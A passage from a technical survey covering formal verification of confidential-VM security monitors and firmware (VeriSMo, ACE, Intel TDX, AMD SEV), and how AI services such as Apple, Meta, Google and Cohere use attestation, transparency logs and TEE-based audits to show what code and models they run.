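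A proof about the code would expose the missing check, but it would still need a model of the processor, which usually also comes from a manual. VeriSMo, a small security program for AMD's confidential VMs, has a proof of each kind and an explicit list of conditions that connects them.

### VeriSMo: a verified module inside the guest

A confidential VM doesn't trust the hypervisor, so it can't rely on some security features that hypervisors used to provide for their guests. SEV-SNP therefore lets a VM divide itself into privilege levels, so that a small security module can run at level 0, the most privileged, while the guest operating system runs at a less privileged level. AMD wrote such a module, the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Programmers can bypass some of the compiler's checks in blocks marked "unsafe", and AMD's module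 had 150 such blocks.

In *VeriSMo*, Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) wrote a module from scratch and verified it with Verus, which checks Rust programs against specifications. VeriSMo starts first when the VM launches, reserves memory for itself, starts the guest operating system at level 3 and then waits for calls. Its design treats both the hypervisor and the guest operating system as untrusted.

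One of its services extends attestation beyond the launch measurement. VeriSMo keeps a running hash, and the guest can add to it whenever it loads something:

new hash = H(old hash, new item)

When a verifier asks for evidence, VeriSMo returns AMD's signed report, which identifies VeriSMo, along with its own report of the running hash. The guest can't remove an item after adding it, but a compromised guest can fail to add one.

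#### A hypervisor that can act at any moment

Verifying an ordinary program usually means stating what is true before a line of code runs and proving what is true afterward. This method fails if a hostile hypervisor can interrupt between any two lines and change the hardware's tables. VeriSMo also runs on several processor cores at once, and these can interfere with each other. Zhou and colleagues handle the hypervisor in one proof and the cores in another.

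The hypervisor proof uses an abstract machine with registers, memory, page tables and AMD's table of page ownership. Each operation is a single machine instruction, which the researchers defined from AMD's manual. The hypervisor and the guest operating system may perform any operation in any order. VeriSMo may perform only operations whose preconditions hold. Write m for the machine's state, inv(m) for the claim that this state is valid, and m′ for the state after some party p performs an operation. The main obligation is:

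if inv(m), and the operation's precondition holds whenever p is VeriSMo, then inv(m′)

From this, Zhou and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is that if VeriSMo can read a secret at some address, anyone else who reads the same physical memory gets only ciphertext or an error. The second is that VeriSMo's next read of its private memory either fails or returns what was there before, whatever the other parties do.

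The preconditions about page ownership come from this proof. On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor assigns a physical page to a guest address, and the VM accepts the assignment with the *pvalidate* instruction, which sets a bit in the table. If the hypervisor later changes the entry, the processor clears the bit, so an accepted address stays bound either to its original page or to no page.

This argument fails if the VM accepts the same address twice. The hypervisor could assign page P to address A, wait for the VM to accept it, also assign page Q to A, and then switch A between the two pages. Arm's RMM prototype had much the same weakness. To prevent this switching, *pvalidate* has the precondition that the VM has not already accepted the address. Another precondition forbids VeriSMo from giving the guest operating system access to VeriSMo's private pages, and a third requires every change to VeriSMo's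 page table to keep each page at a single address.

The proof also showed that, for this theorem, encryption is enough to keep a page secret from the hypervisor. The page's validation bit doesn't also have to be set, a condition that can't be relied on because the hypervisor can clear the bit at any time.

#### Permissions in the code

The abstract machine is secure only if VeriSMo's code respects all these preconditions. The second proof, which is about the Rust program itself, checks this.

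For each piece of memory, the program has a permission, a variable that exists only for the proof and is removed when the program is compiled. It records the address, the value stored there, and the page's entries in the page table and the ownership table. Rust's compiler stops programs from copying certain values, and Verus uses the same rule to stop them from copying permissions. A function that borrows a read-only permission for address 0x1000 can read that address, but the compiler rejects any attempt to write there. Verus rejects an attempt to read 0x2000 because the permission is for a different address.

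Locks extend this to several cores. A core that takes a lock receives the permission for the data it protects, which only one core can hold at a time. When the core releases the lock, it must return the permission and leave the data in a consistent state. For memory that the hypervisor or guest can also write, the permission allows only copying and writing. The proof treats any value read from that memory as arbitrary, so the code must copy the value into private memory before relying on it.

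Unlike the RMM proof, VeriSMo's proof needs no extra abstraction layers for concurrency, because the Rust compiler does some of the checking. Its locking is also simpler, with a single lock for all the guest's memory.

#### Secrets as sets of guesses

Zhou and colleagues also gave VeriSMo's data information-flow types. Each value carries the set of values that an outsider would have to consider possible. If the set contains everything the type allows, the value is secret. If it contains one element, the value is public. An operation on two values applies to every pair of guesses:

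guesses(a op b) = { v op u : v in guesses(a), u in guesses(b) }

A secret byte x can have any value from 0 to 255. Adding 1, with 255 wrapping round to 0, leaves 256 possible values, so the result is as secret as x. The remainder of x divided by 2 has only two possible values. The program cannot use this remainder as a key, which requires the full set of values, but cannot release it either. Multiplying x by 0 leaves one possible value, so the result is public. A cruder system that labels everything computed from a secret as secret would mislabel this last result.

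The types also prevent the program from comparing secret values or using them as memory addresses, because an attacker who watches which instructions run or which memory the program touches could learn the secrets. The program must call a trusted function to release a secret deliberately. After that call, the set has one element, so the program can't keep using a released key as if it were still secret.

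#### The requirement AMD's module had missed

The proof attempt exposed a way for a malicious guest operating system and a malicious hypervisor, working together, to steal the module's keys:

1. The guest asks the module to share guest page 3 with the hypervisor. The module agrees and cancels its earlier acceptance of the page.
2. The hypervisor takes the physical memory behind guest page 0, where the module keeps a secret key, and assigns it to guest page 3.
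3. The guest asks the module to make page 3 private again. The module accepts the page and gives the guest permission to read it.
4. The guest reads the key. Encryption does not help, because the module and the guest belong to the same VM and share its memory encryption key.

The module treats page 3 as recently shared and therefore unable to contain a secret. A lock doesn't help either, because the hypervisor ignores it. The hardware detects a problem only when something next accesses page 0, and by then the guest may have the key.

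The fix is to fill the page with zeros after accepting it and before handing it over. In VeriSMo, the code cannot use a permission for the handover until it has zeroed the page, so Verus rejects the faulty version. AMD's module had the same flaw, which Zhou and colleagues reported in early May 2023 and AMD fixed. COCONUT-SVSM, which replaced AMD's module and reuses much of its code, still had the flaw at an early stage.

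A proof about the code alone would probably have missed this mistake. Every line of the faulty function does what its author intended, and finding the mistake requires a model of what the hypervisor can do between two lines.

#### Six minutes, and what Zhou and colleagues trust

Verus checks both proofs in about six minutes on a machine with 32 cores, so developers can rerun them after every change. Together, the code proof and its specifications have about twice as many lines as the program. In a standard set of Unix benchmarks, Linux ran at nearly the same speed with VeriSMo as without it.

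The following remain trusted:

- The description of AMD's instructions. If *pvalidate* does something on a real chip that the manual omits, the theorem does not cover it.
- Verus, the solver behind it and the Rust compiler.
- The cryptographic library, which other researchers had verified separately.
- VeriSMo's page table at launch, which the proof assumes to be correct.
- The axioms and small wrapper functions that connect the proof to the hardware. VeriSMo has 32 unsafe blocks, compared with 235 in COCONUT-SVSM.

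VeriSMo does not address physical attacks. Its design also depends on a mode that stops the hypervisor from injecting arbitrary interrupts. Mainstream Linux did not support this mode as of version 6.8, so the team used Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor and a modified guest kernel. A customer's application still runs on an ordinary, unverified Linux kernel at level 3. VeriSMo can protect its own keys from that kernel, but not the customer's application.

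### ACE: a RISC-V monitor with a partial proof

Some systems can't use confidential computing without a formal proof, because the highest levels of security certification require one. *Towards a Formally Verified Security Monitor for VM-based Confidential Computing* (Ozga, Hunt and colleagues, 2023) gives aircraft and the control systems of critical infrastructure as examples. The team, at IBM Research, set out to build an open-source monitor in Rust and verify it in Coq. The monitor became part of Assured Confidential Execution (ACE). *ACE* (2025) presents it as a technology that can run on off-the-shelf processors and is meant for embedded RISC-V systems with limited power and chip area.

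ACE's monitor runs at the processor's highest privilege level. At startup it divides memory into an ordinary part, which the hypervisor manages, and a confidential part, which the monitor manages. Every confidential VM begins as a normal VM and calls the monitor to convert it. The monitor moves the VM into confidential memory, measures it, and from then on handles every switch between it and the hypervisor.

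Ozga and colleagues reduced their hardware requirements to eight assumptions so that the design could be ported to other processors. For example, the processor must have at least three privilege levels and be able to block both software and devices from a chosen range of memory. It must also provide a way to clear all the internal state left by a previous program. This last assumption is a strong one, because the Foreshadow attack read secrets from Intel SGX enclaves out of the processor's L1 cache.

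#### The argument with page tokens

The monitor represents each page of confidential memory by a token, a Rust value that the program can hand over but not copy. To put a page in a VM's page table, the monitor must use up the page's token. The 2023 argument for isolation is by contradiction. If the page tables of two VMs contained the same physical memory, they would hold either the same token, which Rust's ownership rules forbid, or different tokens for overlapping memory. The second case cannot arise if the startup code creates one token per page, no other code creates any, and no two tokens overlap.

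In 2023 this was only an outline. Ozga and colleagues suggested that a text search of the source might be enough to show that no other code creates tokens. But showing that tokens never overlap requires a proof, because it depends on address arithmetic, which Rust's compiler doesn't check.

Gäher, Lafeychine and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Foundational Verification to Real-World Rust Code*, supplied a large part of this proof in October 2026. They verified the page tokens and the page allocator, about 600 lines of Rust. The hard step is splitting a large page into smaller ones. A 2 MB page starting at address a becomes 512 pages of 4,096 bytes, and for each i from 0 to 511 the new token covers the addresses from

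a + 4,096 × i up to a + 4,096 × (i + 1)

The proof starts with ownership of the whole 2 MB of memory, divides it into 512 separate pieces, and uses up one piece to create each new token, so nothing is left to create an overlapping token. The researchers first had to extend their tool, RefinedRust, to support several common Rust features that the allocator uses.

Three years after the outline, ACE has a verified method for tracking memory. The verification does not cover the code that sets up the memory hardware from these tokens, or the assembly code that switches between VMs. ACE therefore still lacks a theorem, like the one Li and colleagues proved for Arm's prototype, that a running VM's data stays isolated from the hypervisor.

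The evidence for the finished part is stronger than VeriSMo's. RefinedRust produces a proof that Rocq, the new name for Coq, checks independently, so a bug in RefinedRust's proof search can't produce a false theorem. Readers still have to trust RefinedRust's translation of Rust into Rocq, its model of how Rust programs behave, and the compiler. RefinedRust is also slower. On one 85-line test program, a chess puzzle, it took 635 seconds, while Creusot, a tool that relies on automatic solvers, took about 7.5. Verus checks all of VeriSMo in less time than RefinedRust needed for the puzzle, although on a bigger machine.

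### Models of TDX and SEV built from manuals

A group at the University of Florida modelled the vendors' specifications instead. *Formal Verification of Virtualization-based Trusted Execution Environments* (Witharana, Weerasena and Mishra, 2024) models the life cycle of a VM under Intel TDX. Its companion paper, *Verifying Memory Confidentiality and Integrity of Intel TDX Trusted Execution Environments* (Witharana, Chatterjee and Mishra, 2024), focuses on memory. In June 2026 the group published its SEV model in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, which has a co-author at AMD.

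The method has two kinds of simplification. In one, the researchers model every operation in the specification, whatever they later want to prove. In the other, they keep only the parts that matter for a particular property. They write the model in Rosette, a language that supports the kind of symbolic evaluation Serval uses, and run ordinary test cases on the model to catch mistakes.

The SEV model has about 1,100 lines for the system's tables and commands. Among other things, it tracks each VM's stage of life, its encryption key and the owner of every page. The researchers started with the original version of SEV and added the encrypted registers and page-ownership checks of later versions. They took general definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability, went through the specification for rules that each one requires, and ended up with 23 properties. These are some of them:

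| Property | Type | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| No VM can decrypt memory that belongs to another | Confidentiality | Holds |
| Registers are encrypted whenever a VM stops running | Confidentiality | Holds |
| A VM receives secrets only after attestation | Confidentiality | Holds |
| A VM cannot skip a stage of its launch | Integrity | Holds |
| A page's version number never goes backwards | Integrity | Holds |
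| The hypervisor always regains control | Availability | Holds |
| A VM that is ready to run eventually makes progress | Availability | Fails |

All 14 confidentiality properties and all seven integrity properties held, and the solver took 37 seconds to check the full set on a laptop-class processor. The one failure concerned availability, which TEEs do not guarantee.

The significance of the 22 successes depends on what the solver checked. For page ownership, the published check assigns a page to guest number 42, then has the solver look for any other guest number that the model's table lists as the owner. It finds none, which confirms only that the table returns the owner stored in it. The model represents encryption as a flag on each page, so it can't reveal flaws in how the chip encrypts. The property about version numbers doesn't rule out an attacker restoring old data through the memory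 hardware.

The researchers also don't prove that the 23 properties imply the general definitions they came from, though they argue informally that the properties together cover everything relevant. The definition of confidentiality compares two whole runs, much as TAP's does for enclaves, while most of the properties are separate rules about single steps and stages. It is safer to read the result as showing that the specification, as the researchers understood it, does not break 22 rules.

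That is still useful to AMD. A contradiction in the specification would affect every chip built to it, and a model that runs in under a minute gives AMD a quick way to look for one before the next version. The result gives hardly any direct evidence about the silicon and microcode. If a circuit fails to check the ownership table under some rare combination of events, that flaw won't appear in the manual or the model.

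### Tools on Intel's production code

Intel and AMD divide the work between hardware and firmware differently, which affects what outsiders can verify. AMD relies mainly on the ownership table in hardware and on its separate security processor. Intel puts most of the rules into the TDX Module, a C program that runs in a special processor mode and handles every sensitive request from the hypervisor. The module's source code is public, so researchers can run verification tools on the code itself.

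In a Princeton thesis, *Formal Verification of Key Components of Intel TDX Firmware*, Ateyeh (2025) used the model checker CBMC to check the sequence of calls that creates a confidential VM. Arm uses the same tool for the RMM. In *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026) attempted a broader verification of version 1.5.05 of the TDX module. One of the five authors works at Intel, which also provided funding.

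The module offers 108 functions to the hypervisor and to VMs. The team chose 22 of them and wrote 418 small verification tasks. Many check how a function handles bad input. For example, if the hypervisor passes an invalid address, the function should return the right error code without changing registers it should not touch. Other tasks only check whether the program can reach a certain point, which shows how far a tool has got.

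Beyer and colleagues let each of Intel's special instructions return any value, instead of modeling the behavior described in the manual. They planned to add detail only where this caused false alarms, which in most cases it didn't. A property proved this way holds even if the instructions don't return the values Intel specifies. In this respect the result is stronger than VeriSMo's, though the properties are much simpler.

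The team gave the tasks to six analysis tools. Between them the tools solved 245, or 59%. The results varied a lot between functions:

| What the function does | Tasks | Solved by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Create a VM | 18 | 17 |
| Configure a VM's encryption key | 18 | 16 |
| Initialise a VM | 33 | 11 |
| Start running a VM | 29 | 9 |
| Produce a measurement report | 10 | 5 |
| Take back a page of memory | 25 | 5 |

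A mistake in taking back memory could expose a customer's data, and this operation has one of the worst scores. Three of the six tools solved nothing, often because they couldn't handle firmware reading the same bytes as different types of data. The score reflects the tools' limits more than the quality of Intel's code, and Beyer and colleagues do not report a vulnerability in the module. They found that cutting irrelevant code out of a task can greatly speed up verification. One check that had run for an hour without an answer finished in seconds after the cut.

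Beyer and colleagues spent 10 to 12 person-months on the work and left noninterference, information flow and interactions between several VMs for later. Nobody has published a proof that the TDX Module keeps a VM's data secret from other VMs or from the hypervisor.

Intel instead has a series of expert reviews. Google's 2023 review of TDX listed 81 possible lines of attack, confirmed 10 security flaws and led to five further changes that strengthened the code. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) covers live migration, a later addition that moves a running VM from one machine to another. The TDX module now has to protect the VM's data on both machines and in transit, so reviews and any future proof have more to cover.

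### AMD's security processor

Less is publicly known about AMD. Ozga and colleagues noted in 2023 that AMD had commissioned an independent review of its firmware, but that a review is not a proof. Google's researchers had examined the security processor in 2022 and found serious vulnerabilities through testing. The 2026 model includes the processor's commands as the specification describes them, but not the firmware that carries them out. The paper presenting this model, which has an AMD co-author, describes SEV as often operating without formal assurance. AMD may have verified parts of the firmware or the chip internally.

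Although VeriSMo's own code has one of the most thorough proofs in the field, a remote customer has to trust firmware with no public proof to know that VeriSMo is running. That firmware runs on AMD's security processor, which measures VeriSMo at launch and signs the attestation report.

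## 2024 to 2026: AI services attest what they run, and what that says about the model

Since 2024, several companies have offered AI services in which the user's device checks attestation evidence before it sends a prompt. The device needs the expected measurement for this check, and that value changes whenever the operator updates the software. Meta, for example, releases a new VM image for its WhatsApp service about once a week.

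The messaging app Signal met this problem earlier, with the TEE service that helps its users find their contacts. Signal builds the rules for checking attestation into the app. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services*, call this brittle because every update to the server or its platform requires an update to the app. It also gives one company control of both the app and the server, so that company could send a targeted user a rogue app that accepts a rogue server. They propose publishing each service's rules through the internet's domain name system, with a public record of every change. The AI services use a similar public record for their software.

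### Transparency logs and reproducible builds

A transparency log is a public list whose keeper can add entries but cannot secretly change or remove them. An AI service's operator adds the hash of each software release, and clients refuse to use a server whose measurement isn't in the log. An operator who wanted to give one user a server with a back door would have to publish the hash of that server's software in the log.

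A common way to build such a log is a hash tree. For four entries, e₁ to e₄:

a = H(H(e₁), H(e₂))

b = H(H(e₃), H(e₄))

root = H(a, b)

The keeper signs the root. To prove that e₃ is in the log, the keeper supplies H(e₄) and a. The client hashes e₃, computes b and then the root, and compares the result with the signed root. A proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes. Anyone who saved an earlier root can also demand proof that the new tree still contains the old one.

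A log makes a bad release discoverable, but someone still has to inspect the release. A reproducible build makes this easier because anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same bytes and therefore the same hash. Researchers can then read the source and know that it corresponds to the log entry. Without a reproducible build, they have to inspect the binary, which is slower and makes a subtle back door easier to miss.

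### What four services measure and publish

Apple announced its service in *Private Cloud Compute* in June 2024. Meta followed in April 2025 with *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp*, and describes the current design in a white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026. Google published *Private AI Compute in the cloud* in November 2025. Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, launched the encrypted version of its Model Vault in September 2026 and explains the checks in *Remote Attestation*.

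| Service | What it measures | What outsiders can inspect | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | All code on the server | Hashes in a public log, binary images, some source code | The user's device |
| Meta Private Processing | VM image, containers, models, system prompts, GPU firmware | Hashes in a log that Cloudflare keeps; binaries, for eligible researchers | The WhatsApp app; the VM checks its GPU and the servers it calls |
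| Google Private AI Compute | Server software on AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | Hashes in a public ledger, a summary of an outside audit | The user's device checks the first server; Google's systems check the rest |
| Cohere Model Vault | Firmware, kernel, file system, container rules, GPU firmware | Signed lists of expected values; source code, according to Cohere | The customer's own software on AMD; Intel's verification service on Intel; NVIDIA's service for the GPU |

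#### Apple

Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for the model on a phone or laptop. It runs on Apple's own chips, and a separate security processor loads a signed list of permitted code that nobody can extend while the server is running. The user's device encrypts each request only for servers whose measurements match the public log. Willison (2024), a software developer, called this combination of enforcement and transparency the most impressive part of the design.

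Apple logs the hash of a release before devices accept it but has up to 90 days to publish the software, so a researcher may find a problem only after users have relied on that release for weeks. Apple also makes the chip, writes the software and runs the servers. The log limits what Apple can secretly do in software, but users still have to trust its hardware.

Unusually, Apple openly assumes that an attacker might physically break into a server, and it tries to limit what the attacker would gain. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and each device encrypts its request for only a small subset of the servers. An attacker who controls one server would therefore see only a small share of the requests and could not easily steer a chosen person's request there.

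#### Meta

Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies, using AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100. AMD's launch measurement covers the VM's firmware, kernel, command line and startup files, which contain the hash of the main file system. Software in that file system checks the containers, models and prompts against signed entries from the log before loading them.

The app checks the AMD signature, the firmware version, its own nonce, the public key and every log entry. It also checks a list of withdrawn software, which Meta publishes every three hours and which expires after 24 hours. Researchers have since found a flaw in how the connection combines attestation with TLS.

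According to a footnote in the white paper, Cloudflare's log is an ordinary log without the hash tree described above. Cloudflare signs each hash together with a date and a serial number, so the app can verify that Cloudflare recorded it. If Cloudflare rewrote an old entry, however, outsiders could detect the change only by comparing their own copies.

The security company Trail of Bits found several serious weaknesses in Private Processing. A malicious hypervisor could insert hardware-description tables into the VM, and an attacker could compromise the VM through environment variables, the settings that programs read when they start. The service didn't tie attestation to Meta's machines, so a genuine AMD server elsewhere might have passed. It also didn't enforce the log's namespaces, labels that should stop an approved file of one kind from being used as another.

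Meta now describes countermeasures for several of these problems, including checks on the hardware tables and a log of authorised machines. Trail of Bits also rated the lack of reproducible VM images as high severity. Meta has committed to releasing binaries, which are less useful to a reviewer than source code that rebuilds to the same hash.

#### Google

Google's *Private AI Compute* announcement names two Pixel phone features that use the service: Magic Cue, which makes suggestions, and summaries in the Recorder app. The first server runs in a confidential VM on an AMD processor. The models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, on a platform Google describes as comparable to a typical TEE.

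The phone checks only the first server, which passes the data to other servers only if they match reference values that Google keeps internally. Google publishes the hashes of its application binaries before they handle traffic. But in November 2025 it still listed outside inspection of the attestation evidence as future work, so outsiders could not confirm that the servers were running the published software.

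Google also hired NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, for a review that took 100 person-days. The consultants examined the overall design, the first server and the TPU platform, but the AMD-based confidential computing platform was out of scope. At launch, Google's users seem to have depended more on the company and its auditor than Apple's users did.

#### Cohere

Cohere's customers run a small proxy program on their own machines. On AMD hardware, the proxy checks the CPU evidence itself and sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service. On Intel hardware, Intel Trust Authority checks both and issues a token valid for a few minutes. The expected values come from signed releases in a public log.

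The customer can also click a green shield in Cohere's app to see the attestation details. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns against relying on this display, because nothing connects it to the customer's session. The proxy connects the attestation to the session by encrypting only to a key that the attestation covers.

Cohere's documentation describes the code as open source and reproducible. But *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported at launch that Cohere was still planning to open-source the full serving stack. Customers should try to rebuild the image before they rely on reproducibility as a protection.

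### Cloud providers inside the attestation chain

Cohere's *Security Model* lists the cloud provider among the parties that customers don't need to trust. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, though, AMD's launch measurement covers Microsoft's paravisor, firmware that runs inside the VM beneath the customer's operating system. The paravisor's virtual TPM, a software version of the standard security chip, records and signs the measurements of Cohere's kernel and files. If the paravisor recorded false values, AMD's signature would still be valid. Cohere acknowledges on the same page that some cloud platform components are closed source and that customers have to trust them.

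In *SoK*, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) examined confidential VMs from the three largest cloud providers to find out which components the hardware measures, whether a customer can reproduce the measurements, and whom the customer ends up trusting.

| Offering | What the hardware measures at launch | Can the customer reproduce it? | What measures the customer's operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
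| Azure, AMD | Microsoft's paravisor and firmware | No | The paravisor's virtual TPM |
| Amazon, AMD | Amazon's firmware | Yes | Nothing inside the VM |
| Google Cloud, AMD | Google's firmware | No | Nothing inside the VM |
| Google Cloud, Intel TDX | Google's firmware | No | Google's firmware |

Amazon publishes its firmware's source code, so a customer can confirm the launch measurement. But that measurement covers only the firmware, so two VMs with different operating systems could have the same one. An Amazon tool also modifies the customer's disk image before launch, and the customer can't retrieve the modified image.

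Azure had a different weakness. Its paravisor requested AMD's report once, at startup, and stored it, so a customer could not put a nonce into it. Azure's confidential containers run on Microsoft's own closed-source operating system and agent. The hardware records a hash of the customer's rules for which containers may run, but the customer must trust Microsoft's agent to enforce them.

None of the offerings let a customer attest the whole trusted computing base. The hardware still protects against other tenants and against an administrator who can't replace the firmware, so Eisoldt and colleagues go too far when they conclude from this gap that the products are, strictly speaking, superfluous. Their criticism does hold for a service that promises to exclude the cloud provider entirely. It describes the products of early 2025, when Microsoft was already developing an open-source paravisor.

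Companies that run their own machines have more freedom. Meta starts its VMs with a modified version of open-source firmware from Google, which lets it include the kernel and command line in AMD's launch measurement.

### One prompt from end to end

Suppose the clinic from the earlier example wants an AI model to summarise patient notes. An operator offers an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The model has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, or 16 GB. The operator controls its own firmware, as Meta does, so AMD's launch measurement covers the kernel and its command line.

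A careful version of the service could work like this:

1. The operator divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 bytes, about 3.9 million in total, and builds a hash tree over them. It writes the root of the tree, r, on the kernel's command line.
2. The clinic downloads the weights from the model's developer and computes r itself. It rebuilds the VM image from the published source and computes the expected launch measurement.
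3. The VM starts, and AMD's security processor measures it. Whenever the kernel reads a block of weights from disk, it hashes the block, works up the tree and compares the result with r. This takes about 22 steps in a simple binary tree. If the operator has changed even one byte of the block, the read fails.
4. Software in the VM checks the GPU's attestation report and then copies the weights to the GPU.
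5. The clinic sends a nonce and checks the VM's attestation report and public key, as in the earlier example.
6. The clinic encrypts its prompt with that key. The serving program runs the model and returns the output with a receipt, which is a signature over r, the prompt and the output.

The clinic might now want to make seven claims, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

| Claim | Evidence | What the claim depends on |
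|---|---|---|
| A genuine AMD chip produced the report | Signature and AMD's certificates | AMD's keys |
| The chip has this firmware version | A field in the signed report | AMD's keys and firmware |
| The VM started from this image | The signed launch measurement | AMD's keys and firmware |
| The VM loaded these weights | r, as part of the measured command line | The kernel and serving program |
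| The GPU is in protected mode | The GPU's own signed report | NVIDIA for the setting, the VM's software for the link to this GPU |
| These weights processed this prompt | None from the hardware | The serving program, driver and GPU |
| The model returned this output | The receipt | The serving program, driver and GPU |

The hardware signs the evidence for the chip, the firmware version and the image. For the weights, it signs only r. The claim about the weights also requires that the kernel checks each block and that the serving program reads its weights only from that disk. The clinic has the source code and can inspect it for both, but a valid signature doesn't prove either.

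For example, the serving program might include an option to download a smaller model when the service is busy. The launch measurement would match, r would be correct, and the GPU would pass its checks, but the clinic would sometimes get answers from the wrong model. To catch this, someone would have to notice the option in the code.

The receipt similarly shows only that a program with access to the VM's private key signed this combination of prompt, output and r. If the program always writes r, even when it used the smaller model, the false receipts will still have valid signatures. The same is true of the 64 bytes a VM can add to AMD's report, because AMD's processor signs whatever the software puts there.

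Without receipts, the clinic would know only that the output came through its encrypted connection, and would have no evidence to show anyone else. Some services provide part of that evidence. Phala's *Attestation Report* documents an AI gateway that attests the public keys for its receipts. Cohere attaches a certificate to each response, which it describes as proof of the policy, CPU, GPU and software, but its description doesn't mention the text of the prompt or the answer.

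The clinic has no direct evidence that the GPU calculated correctly, since the GPU's report doesn't cover the programs it runs. The weights are public, so the clinic can rerun a few prompts on its own copy of the model and compare the outputs. Random sampling and small numerical differences may prevent an exact match, but enough tests would probably reveal a switch to a much weaker model.

### When the weights are secret

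Most commercial developers don't publish their best models' weights, so a client can't do the second step of the example. The client receives a hash of a file it can't get. Meta's service works this way for models and system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to a model). The log contains their hashes, but even researchers don't get the files.

Users can still compare such a hash to check whether they got the same model as each other and to see when the model changes. An operator also can't switch one person to a special version without creating a log entry. But users can't tell from the hash how the model behaves, what data the developer trained it on, or whether it has a hidden tendency to favour certain products.

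Trail of Bits found models stored as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when opened. Meta argues that its private files contain no code and that it loads models in a newer format that holds only weights. A secret model in that format can't directly open a network connection.

The model can still affect what leaves the TEE. When a question needs current information, the model writes a web search query, and the service sends it in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search company. The attested code limits each prompt to five queries of 100 characters, so at most 500 characters can leave per prompt. Meta instructs the model to include as little as possible, but both the model and the instructions are secret. Users can read the queries afterward or turn web search off.

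According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, any change to the model changes the measurements. Cohere's detailed list of fields covers the kernel, command line, file system and container rules, but has no separate entry for the weights. A customer who needs one exact model should ask Cohere which of these values includes the hash of its weights.

#### Releasing a model only to approved code

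Attestation is also useful to a developer that wants to run its model on a customer's machines without letting the customer copy the weights. In a reference design from NVIDIA, the developer delivers encrypted weights and keeps exclusive control of them, while the customer controls the inputs and where the outputs go.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains how the company built a system of this kind on Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers. The developer gives the decryption key to a key broker, which runs in its own confidential VM. The broker releases the key only after the serving program proves what code it is running.

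The launch measurement covers the machine's base image but not the containers the machine starts later. Two containers on the same machine therefore have the same launch measurement, even if one is the approved server and the other is a program that copies the weights. Confidential AI had to add an identity for each workload, based on both the container image and its startup arguments. If either differs from what was approved, the broker withholds the key.

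The serving program has access to the developer's unencrypted weights, so a bug that lets users read its memory could expose the weights even though the broker released the key to the right code.

### After launch

Run-time integrity means that a VM runs only approved code after it starts. A launch measurement gives no evidence of this, as the clinic's first example showed.

Cohere presents its short-lived tokens and new nonces as evidence of a deployment's current state. The signature is recent, but the launch values it covers were recorded when the VM started. Values that software in the VM records later may not reveal an attacker who takes over the serving program without loading a new file.

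To reduce this risk, Apple prevents its servers from loading any code outside the signed list. Meta regularly restarts its VMs, so an intruder would have to break in again. Cohere uses a read-only file system and checks its contents with a hash tree. These measures make attacks harder and shorter, but they still depend on the measured operating system working correctly.

*PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) moves part of the check out of the operating system. Its monitor, like VeriSMo, runs at the most privileged level of an AMD confidential VM. On Linux, a program's memory becomes executable mainly when the program starts, loads a shared library, or changes existing memory from data to code. A modified kernel reports these events to the monitor, which hashes the file, looks it up in a list of permitted files, and allows or blocks it.

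The monitor also logs each decision and ties the log to a virtual TPM that runs at its own privilege level. A remote verifier can replay the log and compare the result with a signed value. VeriSMo's running hash depends on the guest to add each item, whereas this monitor can refuse to run a file that isn't on its list.

The attackers in the paper's threat model control the host, the network or ordinary programs in the VM, but an attacker who controls the guest kernel might not report an event. The system also focuses on machine code in files. AI services use a lot of Python, which an interpreter reads as data, and model weights are data too, so both would probably need a separate check.

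### Safety benchmarks inside a TEE

A safety benchmark is a standard set of prompts with a method for scoring a model's answers. Published scores are hard to verify. The developer may not want to share the model's weights with an auditor, who may not want to share the questions because the developer could train the model on them. Even if they agree on a score, users can't tell whether the model they are using is the one that was tested.

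Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a TEE that neither side controls. Their design has three stages:

1. The developer can have a TEE compress the model so that it fits into limited memory. The TEE publishes an attestation that links the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring code. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which restricts what the auditor's code and the model can do. It publishes the score in a transparency log, together with an attestation that contains the hashes of the model, code and questions.
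3. When the developer later offers the model to users, another TEE checks that the model's hash matches the log. For each prompt, it returns an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the output and the score.

The third stage would have given the clinic a better record than Cohere's certificates, because that record includes the text. The record still depends on the measured program accurately reporting which model produced the output.

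The team built a prototype with Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's own isolation technology. They used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, in its version with 8 billion parameters. Nitro Enclaves had no GPU, so they compressed the weights to four bits each and ran the model on a CPU. They sent 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, and compared the enclave with an ordinary CPU server and with a GPU that ran the uncompressed model:

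| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 4 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary server but cost 2.2 times as much, mostly because it needed a machine at twice the hourly price. It cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 for this comparison, but that is the ratio of the ordinary server's cost to the GPU's.

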